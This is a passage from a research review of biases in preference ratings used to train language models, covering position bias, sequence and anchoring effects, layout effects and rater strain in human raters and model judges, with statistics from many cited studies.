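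Some other studies find an even smaller position effect. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which also used data with random positions, people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time. An even split could still hide some raters who favor the first answer and others who favor the second, so showing the same pair in both orders is more informative. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study of human and model judgments, did this for a random 10% of its comparisons. The human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time on average, so any position effect in either direction can only have been small.

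Ordinary inconsistency could explain all of the apparent order effect among crowdworkers in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The crowdworkers saw pairs in both orders and chose the same slot both times in 20% of cases. Someone flipping a coin would choose the first slot twice in 25% of pairs. A rater with no preference for either slot who picks the better answer 72% of the time would choose the first slot twice in 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 20% of pairs.

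The largest imbalance in human judgments, and the hardest to interpret, comes from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgments in seven languages to test model judges. Excluding ties, annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so we can't tell from these figures whether annotators leaned towards slot A or the answers in slot A were better.

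Position may matter more to users in a hurry. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two code completions, one above the other, in random order. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) later reused these data but kept only the cases where the programmer took the second completion, because people might accept the first without looking at the second. That position effect would be unrelated to how people weigh answers.

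None of these results supports the idea that raters treat the first answer as a reference point and are reluctant to give it up. In PRISM-X, the best-controlled of the human results, raters leaned towards the answer in the last position. Loss aversion could still affect raters but be outweighed by their fresher memory of the later answer, and none of these experiments separates the two effects.

### Language models as raters

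Kirk and colleagues reran their study with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. The simulated user read the real person's four conversations in one version and had its own conversations in the other. The table shows the odds of ranking each slot best, relative to slot A.

| Slot | People | Simulated users reading real conversations | Simulated users holding their own |
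|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| D | 1.19 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the candidate in the first slot best in 44.9% of trials and the one in the last slot best in 7.2%. This order effect is much stronger than the human one and runs in the opposite direction. Kirk and colleagues attribute it to models receiving the candidates as one long sequence of text.

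Because the candidates appeared in random order, these simulated users still ranked the four models the same way overall as people did. They were much worse at predicting individual preferences, picking the real person's favourite in 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. The model that the same person gave the highest numerical rating was their favourite 68.8% of the time. Position probably explains only part of the simulated users' poor predictions, since they also talked about different things than the real people did.

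Model judges (language models that compare answers in place of people) vary a lot in how much they favor one position. Mikhailov and colleagues gave twelve of them the same pairs in both orders and scored their preference for either position from +1 (always the first) to −1 (always the second). Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored +0.48, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.01, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.07. A score near zero doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, since Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 but kept its verdict after a swap only 68% of the time.

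Even a capable model can favor one slot. In the study where people split evenly between the slots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second answer over 60% of the time. The bias can also differ between two models from the same company. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used 29 questions with two answers of nearly equal quality and ran each comparison 50 times. The first slot won most of the runs on 21 questions with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4.1-mini it did so on 17, a result that could easily be chance.

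In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), language models judged an answer against itself, so any verdict other than a tie had to come from position. DeepSeek declared a tie in 95.8% of these comparisons. Nemotron did so in only 42.3% and strongly favored the first slot. When there were four different candidates, DeepSeek chose the last one 44.6% of the time and Nemotron chose the first one 67.5% of the time. Researchers could give human raters the same test by adding a few identical pairs to their queue.

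A developer who replaces human raters with a model therefore can't assume that the model will show the same position effects. They need to measure its position bias with the prompt and number of candidates they plan to use. This is easy because they can run every pair in both orders without fatigue or memory of the first verdict affecting the second.

### A position term in the Bradley-Terry model

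Write d for the true score difference, r(A) − r(B), and add a term b for the pull of the first slot:

P(A preferred when shown first) = σ(d + b)
P(A preferred when shown second) = σ(d − b)

b is positive when raters favour the first slot and negative when they favour the second. If the first and second responses in HelpSteer2-Preference were equally good on average, its imbalance would correspond to a b of roughly −0.13. The odds ratios in PRISM-X imply that people favoured slot D over slot A by about 0.17, while simulated users who held their own conversations favoured slot A over slot D by about 1.8.

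Now suppose that each order is equally likely. The average chance of preferring A is

½ × [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

If the answers are equally good, this is exactly one half, whatever the value of b. If A is better, d is positive, and σ(d − b) is greater than σ(−d − b), which equals 1 − σ(d + b). The two terms in the brackets then add up to more than 1, so A wins more than half the time. A balanced order therefore keeps the ranking, but the estimated difference shrinks. With a true difference of 0.5:

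| b | Better answer wins when first | Wins when second | Average | Difference a plain Bradley-Terry model infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

A rater with b = 2 picks the first slot most of the time, regardless of quality. When each pair is shown in both orders, those picks cancel out, and only the remaining judgments provide information about the answers.

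*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the shrinkage. Let D be the share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices when the answers are equally good. Small differences are multiplied by about 1 − D². For b = 2, D is 0.76 and the factor is 0.42, so a difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.21. For b = 0.17, the size of the human lean in PRISM-X, the difference shrinks by less than 1%.

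The formula fits real model judges well, with a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and observed shrinkage on a logarithmic scale across 15 of them. Having the same judge see each pair in both orders and averaging the results doesn't undo the shrinkage, because it produces the same average. For one judge, Llama-4-Scout, the sensitivity to quality estimated this way was 54% of the estimate with a position term.

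An analysis that ignores position can make a biased judge look careless. Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity on one dataset, but 15th once Liu and colleagues added a position term to their model. A company that drops raters whose choices seem only weakly related to quality could make the same mistake with people.

Shrinking every difference by the same factor would do little harm in training, because the developer could compensate by lowering the penalty β. Multiplying all rewards by 0.42, for example, has the same effect on the policy as raising β from 0.1 to about 0.24. But small differences shrink more than large ones, and Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that averaged judgments generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose A is 1.5 points better than B, and B is 1.5 points better than C. With b = 2, the averaged choices imply a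 gap of 0.73 for each of those pairs and 1.83 between A and C, but a Bradley-Terry model would require 1.45 between A and C. This mismatch hardly matters at the values of b found in human raters.

### When random order isn't enough

The calculation assumes that each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. If one model's answers always appear second, we can't distinguish a preference for the second slot from a preference for that model, which is the problem with HelpSteer2-Preference. A reward model trained on such data would reward whatever sets that model's answers apart, such as their length or formatting. It would overrate those answers by 0.13 points if b = −0.13 and by 2 points if b = −2.

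Even if a model appears in each slot equally often overall, it could always appear first against one rival and always second against another, which would bias both comparisons. In one calculation by Liu and colleagues, a judge with b = 1 sees the better answer first in 40% of comparisons, and its estimated sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.53. Imbalance and shrinkage can also change which model ranks highest. On a set of model judgments from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the plain formula ranked claude-v1 highest, while the version with a position term ranked GPT-4 highest, as human voters did.

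To estimate b, a developer needs the order of the answers to vary in a way that the scores can't explain. The simplest way to get this variation is to show some pairs in both orders. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes position bias easier to estimate than length bias. A developer can change an answer's position without changing the answer, but its length is the same in either position, so ordinary comparisons can't separate a taste for long answers from a judgment that they are better.

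All of this depends on recording the order. A dataset that stores only the preferred and rejected answers doesn't show which slot each one appeared in. If the order was random, the ranking still holds, but nobody can check that it was random or estimate b. Filtering can also make position predict preference. In the code data described above, the preferred completion always comes second, so a judge that sees the pairs in that order and always picks the second slot would get a perfect score.

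Finally, b may not be constant. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position bias was more noticeable when the two models were close in quality and almost disappeared when they differed greatly. The human imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference was also concentrated in slight preferences. Even a constant b would produce some of this pattern. A b of 0.13 shifts the probability of choosing an answer by about 3 percentage points when the two answers are equal, but by only about half a point when the true difference is 3.

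If b grows as the candidates get closer, a balanced order still favours the better answer in each pair. But it shrinks small differences more than large ones, and a model with a single b can't correct for this. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a related case in Llama 3.1 70B. Position decided 72% of its choices when it had written one of the product descriptions, compared with 26% of its other choices. This made its preference for its own descriptions look weaker, at 63% instead of 83%, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

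## Do earlier answers change how raters judge the next one?

When people judge texts one after another, earlier texts affect the next judgment, but the effect is usually small and can go either way. Psychologists call it contrast when a good answer makes the next one look worse, and assimilation when it makes the next one look better. You'd expect contrast if raters use the earlier answer as a reference point, and assimilation if they anchor on its score.

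### How to tell them apart

The best test has two groups of raters score the same answer, one group just after judging an excellent answer and the other just after judging a poor one. Contrast predicts a lower score from the group that saw the excellent answer, and assimilation predicts a higher one. The test has to assign raters to the groups at random. In ordinary data, a good answer may follow another good one simply because the same model wrote both.

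Often researchers only have the finished scores. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, used a regression for such cases:

score = a + c × previous score + g × true quality + noise

The coefficient c is zero if people judge each item independently, positive if there is assimilation and negative if there is contrast. Generous people give high scores to everything, which would make c positive even if earlier items had no effect. Mathur and colleagues therefore adjusted their translation scores for differences in how workers used the scale before testing for an effect.

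A negative c is harder to interpret because it could come from contrast or from the gambler's fallacy, in which a person who has just answered "yes" several times feels that a "no" is due. The gambler's fallacy depends on the label the person gave, while contrast depends on the quality of the item they saw, and in most datasets label and quality are correlated.

### Queues of texts

The evidence closest to the rating of model answers comes from machine translation. In data that Mathur and colleagues reanalysed, at least 15 crowdworkers scored each batch of 100 translated sentences on a 100-point slider. They scored a translation higher after a good one than after a bad one, an effect called assimilation. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations in single workers' scores and 0.12 in averages over 15 workers. Averaging didn't remove it because all the workers scored the batch in the same order.

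For reliable workers, c was only 0.03, so a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03. This probably understates the effect, because the measure of true quality was the average score of workers who had all seen the same order, and that average already included any shift they shared. c fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because workers were still learning the scale at the start. For workers who had failed the quality checks, c was much higher, at 0.19, and didn't fall as the batch went on.

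In two yes-or-no tasks, workers were instead less likely to repeat their previous answer. When they judged which of two events in a text happened first, c was −0.57 among the more accurate workers. In a logistic regression, this means that a worker who gives an answer 50% of the time after the opposite answer would give it only 36% of the time after the same answer. The effect was weaker (−0.17) when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. This might be contrast, but the gambler's fallacy seems at least as likely, since it's hard to see how one pair of events could make the next pair look later.

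Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that the order in which people saw tweets affected whether they labelled them as hate speech or offensive language. This matters for safety data, where raters read a lot of abuse in a row. But order effects alone are weak evidence of reference dependence, because tiredness, practice or getting used to insults could also cause them.

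In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people score texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). In an interview afterwards, one annotator suspected that several subjective texts in a row had made them look for signs of objectivity and rate the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have. This would be a contrast effect, but it is one person's impression and nobody tested it.

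*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this more carefully, using translations shown side by side. Professional translators scored Japanese translations from nine machine systems and one human, with one to four translations on a screen. The same translation appeared with different neighbours on different screens, so the researchers could compare its scores beside stronger and weaker translations. A stronger neighbour lowered the score by about half a point out of 100, a contrast effect that is tiny compared with the differences between systems.

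Other figures from this experiment also count against strong contrast. The gap between the best and worst system was 22 points when translations appeared one at a time and 17 to 19 points when they appeared together, whereas contrast should have widened it by making good translations look better and bad ones worse. With three translations per screen, scores for the same document were 13 points apart within a screen and 18 points apart across screens. Zouhar and colleagues interpret this as greater consistency, but mild assimilation between neighbours would produce the same pattern.

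Effects of this size shouldn't worry a developer much if the queue is randomly ordered. The shift then acts like noise, because the reward model can't predict the previous item from the current one. Giving each rater a separate random order, as Mathur and colleagues recommend, also helps the errors on each item average out. If the order isn't random, the shift can become a systematic bias, for example when raters always judge a new model's answers right after an old model's.

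### Cautious first scores

Raters also start a queue without knowing how good or bad the answers will get. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this problem with circles instead of texts, so that the right answer was beyond dispute. They showed 240 online workers five circles of different sizes, one at a time, and asked how large each was compared with the whole set. Workers chose one of ten bins, from the smallest 10% to the largest 10%. They earned a bonus for accuracy and couldn't go back. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders.

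The same circle got different scores depending on when it appeared. Scores for different circles were closer together at the start than at the end. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest got somewhat higher ones. Wang and Pananjady attribute this to workers starting cautiously because more extreme circles may still be coming. An excellent item therefore gets a lower score if it is rated first, and a terrible item gets a higher one.

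In another experiment, 50 workers judged ten circles each. The last five were the same large circles for everyone, but half the workers first saw five small circles and the other half first saw the same large ones. On average, workers rated the last five circles 8.99 out of 10 after seeing small ones and 6.78 after seeing large ones.

Most of this apparent contrast effect comes from the instructions, which told workers to compare each circle with their own set of ten. Perfect answers would have averaged about 8 in the mixed set and 5.5 in the set of large circles. Better evidence of a bias is that workers who saw the large circles twice gave them 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second, although the correct answers hadn't changed.

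Scores can even contradict what people know. Wang and Pananjady showed 50 workers the smallest circle first, then the three largest in increasing order, and finally the second smallest. Afterwards, 25 workers correctly remembered that the last circle was bigger than the first, but 16 of them had not given it a higher score. They had given the first circle a cautious, middling score, and the last one looked small after three large ones.

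Such reversals are hard to avoid for anyone who scores items only by comparison with earlier ones. Suppose four items are numbered from worst (1) to best (4), and each score depends only on an item's place in the queue and its rank among the items so far. In the order 1, 3, 4, 2, the last item ranks second from the bottom and must score higher than the first to avoid a reversal. In the order 4, 1, 2, 3, the last item ranks third from the bottom and must score lower than the first. But the first item gets the same score in both orders, because the person has nothing to compare it with. The last item would therefore have to score lower when it ranks third from the bottom than when it ranks second from the bottom, even though a higher rank should earn a higher score.

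### Correcting the scores

Wang and Pananjady turn this into a simple formula. Let t be an item's place in the queue and r its rank among the items so far, where 1 is the worst. The expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

score = r / (t + 1)

The first item always gets 1/2, whatever its quality. The second gets 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. If every order is equally likely, these scores minimize the expected squared error in guessing each item's place in the final ranking. Cautious early scores are therefore a reasonable response to not knowing what comes next.

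The correction algorithm runs the formula backwards:

1. Take the scores in the order in which the person gave them, and start with an empty list.
2. Multiply each score by t + 1 and round to the nearest whole number from 1 to t. This estimates the item's rank among the items so far.
3. Insert the item at that place in the list, moving better items up by one.
4. After the last item, read the ranking off the list.

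The table applies this to the order that misled so many workers, using the scores that the formula predicts.

| Circle (1 = smallest) | Score | Score × (t + 1) | List so far, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Sorting by the raw scores would put circle 2 below circle 1, but the algorithm gets the order right.

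People already have some sense of scale when they rate their first item. The first circle's score depended partly on its size, perhaps because workers had seen example shapes in the instructions or knew how big their screen was. A second version of the algorithm therefore assumes that the person has already seen n₀ items, and divides by n₀ + t + 1 instead of t + 1. The larger n₀ is, the closer the result comes to the raw ranking.

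The results on real scores were mixed. In the experiment with all 120 orders, the raw scores already gave a good ranking and the algorithm overcorrected, especially with a small n₀. The algorithm beat the raw scores in the experiments with lopsided orders, although it needed an n₀ of about 5 or 10 in the one with ten circles. Wang and Pananjady suggest using it alongside raw scores, for example to flag cases for a second look.

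I expect it to help little with experienced raters, who have seen thousands of answers and so have a very large n₀. It could be more useful for a new rater's first few dozen scores, if the developer has recorded their order. Nobody has tried it on scores for chatbot answers.

### Giving raters a benchmark

A developer can also give raters a reference point in advance. In *RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023), 40 annotators scored chatbot replies from 1 to 5 while looking at another reply to the same message that already had a score. They had instructions to use this second reply as a benchmark and to revise its score if it seemed wrong. At least three people judged each of about 10,000 dialogues.

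The raters' agreement was moderate, with a kappa between 0.53 and 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shi and colleagues don't report a comparison group that scored the same replies without a benchmark, so we can't tell whether the benchmark improved agreement or shifted the scores.

A benchmark reply gives all annotators the same visible reference point, but it doesn't remove reference dependence. A mistake in the benchmark's score can spread to the scores of replies that annotators compare with it. The benchmark reply and its displayed score could also have opposite effects on the new score, with the reply acting as a reference point and the displayed score as an anchor. An experimenter could separate these effects by varying the benchmark reply's quality and its displayed score independently.

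Describing the points on a scale is a milder way to do this. Zouhar and colleagues gave translators a scale that explained each range in words, such as "usable only after substantial revision" for 45 to 60%. Two translators scoring the same text then differed by 13.4 points on average, compared with 15.9 under the older method. The new method also had a tutorial and fixed steps of 5%, so the descriptions may explain only part of the difference.

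### The previous answer in a conversation

The order of a queue is easy to randomise, but the turns of a conversation have to come in sequence. In a conversation, the previous answer is also unlikely to be typical, because the rater has usually picked it.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic collected some of its early data. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two candidate responses at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. They picked the better response in the helpfulness task and the more harmful one in the red-teaming task, where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues note that the helpfulness conversations therefore become more desirable as they go on, while the red-teaming conversations become less so.

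*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) selects more strongly at the start. Up to four models answer a participant's opening message, and the participant rates each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software records as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model then continues the conversation, and the participant rates two of its answers at each later turn. The 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations, averaging 3.4 turns each.

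If quality follows a bell curve and the rater always picks the best answer, the chosen answer is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean when there are two to choose from, and 1.03 above it when there are four. Real raters make mistakes, so the true figures are lower. Still, a rater in PRISM typically reaches the second turn with a fairly good answer fresh in mind, and contrast with it would make the next two answers look worse.

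A fall in scores after the first turn wouldn't by itself show that earlier answers change how raters judge the next one, because scores could fall for other reasons. The winning answer got the highest score partly through luck, and luck doesn't carry over to the next turn (regression to the mean). Follow-up questions may also be harder. The two later answers also come from one model and resemble each other more, which is how Kirk and colleagues explain why their scores are closer together.

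The chosen answer also changes the conversation, because the user reacts to it and it becomes part of the model's input for later replies. If the first answer recommends a trip to Lisbon, the next question will probably be about Lisbon, and a reply about Porto would be worse regardless of anyone's reference point. So an honest judgment should depend to some extent on the previous answer.

To limit carry-over between conversations, Kirk and colleagues hid the number behind the slider from participants. Participants therefore couldn't easily repeat or adjust an earlier score, but they could still remember how good the last answer was.

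No published experiment seems to vary the quality of the previous answer in a conversation while keeping the next one the same. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. The experimenter writes a conversation with two questions and prepares a good and a poor answer to the first. The second question has to make equal sense after either answer, and its own answer mustn't depend on what came before. For example, a user could ask how to store fresh basil and then how long to boil an egg. The experimenter randomly assigns each rater to see the good or the poor answer about basil, and all raters then score the same answer about the egg.

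Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. A third group that sees no first answer would show whether good answers lower the next score or poor ones raise it. Half of the raters could read the first answer without scoring it, while the others also score it. This would help separate the effect of the answer's quality from the influence of the score the rater gave it.

The experiment would need about 700 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the middle of the range in the translation data.

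It's unclear whether a poor answer would raise or lower a rater's judgment of the next one. The rater might be pleasantly surprised by a decent answer, or might have decided that the assistant is bad and read its next answer with suspicion. The second effect, assimilation, is more plausible here than in a queue of unrelated items, because both answers appear to come from the same source.

Earlier answers should affect choices between two candidates less than they affect scores, unless raters weigh several qualities separately. For example, a rater who has read a long, thorough answer might then mind the missing detail in a short candidate more than usual.

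### Rising expectations

A rater's reference point may also drift over months. Bai and colleagues trained new models about once a week and had crowdworkers talk to each one, which improved both the models and the data. A worker who stayed for the whole project would have got used to better and better answers. If their expectations rose too, they might have given a 5 at the end to an answer they would have given a 6 early on. Bai and colleagues did not measure this, and their workers compared answers, which is less sensitive to such drift than scoring them.

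Researchers could test whether raters' expectations rise over time by putting the same old answers into the queue every few months. Falling scores overall wouldn't prove it, because people also ask harder questions once they trust a model with them. If scores for the repeated answers fall among long-serving raters but not among new raters with little experience of chatbots, experience with better answers is the likely cause. Wang and Pananjady mention a similar routine in large-scale essay marking, where organisers occasionally insert calibration essays and tell graders when their scoring drifts.

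PRISM allows a quicker but weaker check. Before rating any answers, its participants reported how often they used language models; 7% used them every day and 21% every week. If frequent users scored the same models lower, that would be consistent with their having higher expectations. But people who like chatbots probably use them more, which could hide the effect.

### The strain of distressing work

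Reading about abuse or self-harm all day may change raters in a lasting way, beyond any effect of comparing one answer with the last. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this a rater state shift. They expect raters under sustained strain to come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, validate them unconditionally and put off practical advice.

They say raters might bring the strain from other work, such as labelling harmful content for the same contractor, or develop it during preference rating when the prompts are distressing. Public sources rarely show whether the same people do both kinds of work. Anthropic's 2022 project is a partial exception. Bai and colleagues warned red-teamers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task, so some people may well have gone straight from one task to the other. It is not known whether the switch changed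 their judgments.

Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. For preference raters, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer only predictions and a plan for testing them. Their most direct prediction is that the more distressing content a rater has seen in total, the more they prefer validating answers. Only companies with records of each rater's work can check this, and even in those records, the tasks may have changed as exposure grew.

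Outsiders could look for signs of rater strain in finished models. The proposed test uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measures how quickly and strongly a model validates the user. A model trained on strained raters' judgments should be unusually comforting on distressing prompts but normal on neutral ones. However, a company might also train a model to behave this way on purpose.

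The proposed pilot can't answer this question either. It compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model for which GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the newly generated preference comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot only as a check that their measures work.

A controlled experiment would be more convincing. It could randomly assign raters to work through distressing or neutral material, then have them all judge the same answers. It would need ethical review because the distressing material could harm raters. It would also have to distinguish strain from ordinary contrast. Contrast should fade after a few normal answers and favour anything better than what came before, while strain should last longer, perhaps beyond a break, and mainly favour comforting answers to people in distress.

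## Do anchors and wording change the ratings people give?

Changing the layout of a labelling task changes the labels people give, usually by a few percentage points. People also sometimes give the same answer very different scores, although nobody yet knows how often or why. The evidence on anchors is clearer for model judges than for human raters.

### Labels suggested by a machine

To save money, some companies have a model label their data first and then ask people to correct its mistakes. The model's label may then act as an anchor. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how 2,784 online workers handle such suggestions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and said whether the claim was correct. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, so they controlled which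 ones were wrong.

The researchers randomly varied three things. Half the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The first three suggestions were all correct for some workers and all wrong for the others. Half the workers could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. Everyone then judged the same seven remaining suggestions, four of which were wrong.

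Workers who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both incorrect and correct, so their accuracy was about the same as that of the others (68% against 66%). The bonus made no clear difference. Neither did the first three suggestions, which counts against the idea that people form a lasting impression of a system from its first few answers.

About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable views of AI accepted more wrong suggestions, and the sceptics were more accurate. This fits the idea that trust makes an anchor stronger, but the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

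Every worker saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how they would have judged without one. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. People who don't understand the rules would probably get these tables wrong even without a suggestion, so the 31% isn't good evidence of strong anchoring. Workers were also willing to overrule the supposed AI. In one table, only 21% of them accepted a suggestion that was correct but hard to verify.

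The typing result reflects effort more than anchoring, and it probably applies to raters of chatbot answers too. If raters see a model's score and are asked for a written reason only when they change it, more of them will keep it.

### Why agreement means less after a suggestion

Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between raters can overstate quality when they all saw the same suggestion.

An invented example shows how much seeing a model's answer can inflate agreement. Suppose raters and a model each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If they all work independently, two raters agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions, and a rater agrees with the model equally often. Now suppose the raters see the model's answer first, and half of the time each rater accepts it without checking. Their accuracy is still 70%, because the answers they accept are right as often as their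 own. But two raters now agree about 69% of the time, and a rater agrees with the model 79% of the time.

Half of the judgments are copies of the model's answer, so the 79% is not proof that the model can replace the raters. A fair check needs raters who haven't seen that answer.

### Model judges that see an earlier score

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were of moderate to good quality and included summaries, creative writing and answers to factual questions.

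The judges scored each text with no note, with a note saying it was a revision, and with a longer note that also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. They ran every combination of model, text, condition and randomness setting 100 times, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations.

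Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the longer note than with no note. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.03 and 0.27 for the other five. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The share of evaluations at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The number itself may not have caused the drop. The longer note also gave an attempt number and implied that the text had failed before, which is a reason to look harder for faults. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment didn't test whether a high score would raise ratings.

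If anchoring is at work, a low earlier score should also reduce the new score more than a moderate one does, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no note and 4.36 with the longer note, and changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. This looks more like a reaction to a past failure than anchoring on the earlier score. But on a summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, which is consistent with anchoring.

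Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. On 219 messages where the longer note contained a wrong label, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 76% without the note and 68% with it. It labelled 167 of these messages correctly without the note, but switched to the suggested wrong label on 17 of them when the note was included. On another 222 messages, which an older model had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 labelled 22% correctly when it was shown no earlier label and 11% when it was shown the older model's mistake.

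An instruction to ignore the earlier label removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. A similar instruction didn't reduce the drop in scores on the summary, so a developer can't assume that such an instruction will work.

A rater who is unsure has good reason to take a competent judge's earlier score into account, because that score is evidence about the text. But the new score is then partly a copy of the old one, so a developer who averages the two counts the old one more than once.

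This design would also work on people. Some raters would see a random high score, some a random low score and some no score, with the note otherwise the same. This would show how much a displayed score shifts human ratings, which the experiment with the emissions tables couldn't show.

### The same questions on different screens

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) kept the questions and definitions the same but changed how the questions appeared on the screen. They had 917 American online workers label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned layouts, and three workers per layout labelled each of the 3,000 tweets.

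| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

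Workers gave the fewest labels of both kinds when the two questions shared a screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. People may tick one box that fits and move on, whereas separate screens make them consider each question.

When workers went through all the tweets twice, they used each label more often if it came first. Tiredness probably explains part of this. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation on labelling, reports that people became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they labelled more tweets. Contrast might also contribute, because hate speech may seem a serious charge to someone who has just called the same tweet merely offensive.

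The size of the order effect varies between studies. In a 2022 experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, people called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The gap was only 1.4 points in the newer study's most similar comparison, between the layouts with two screens per tweet.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout and compared the models' predictions for new tweets. For offensive language, predictions from the four models trained on split-screen labels agreed closely with each other (0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but less with those from the model trained on one-screen labels (0.68 to 0.75). The layout is the most likely cause of this difference, because all five models were trained on the same tweets and nearly the same number of labels. The predictions for hate speech did not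 show this difference.

The effect on accuracy was small. On labels from all five layouts, the one-screen model got 77% right for offensive language and the others got 79% to 80%, after adjusting for how common the label was. This comparison was a little unfair to the one-screen model, since four-fifths of the test labels came from the other layouts.

These workers labelled tweets, not chatbot answers, but developers ask similar yes-or-no questions when they collect data on harmful answers. A company that redesigns its rating page midway through a project could see the share of answers labelled offensive rise by several percentage points even if the model stayed the same.

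### Scores against comparisons

Bigger changes in format might have bigger effects, since people's choices between gambles often contradict the prices they put on them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for similar contradictions in judgments of a chatbot's answers. They had online workers score 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and had other workers compare the same answers in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The answer with the higher score should win the comparison, and two answers with equal scores should tie. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs.

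| Result from the scores | Comparison: tie | Comparison: A better | Comparison: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| A scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| B scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but most of that disagreement involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, so the problem is much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

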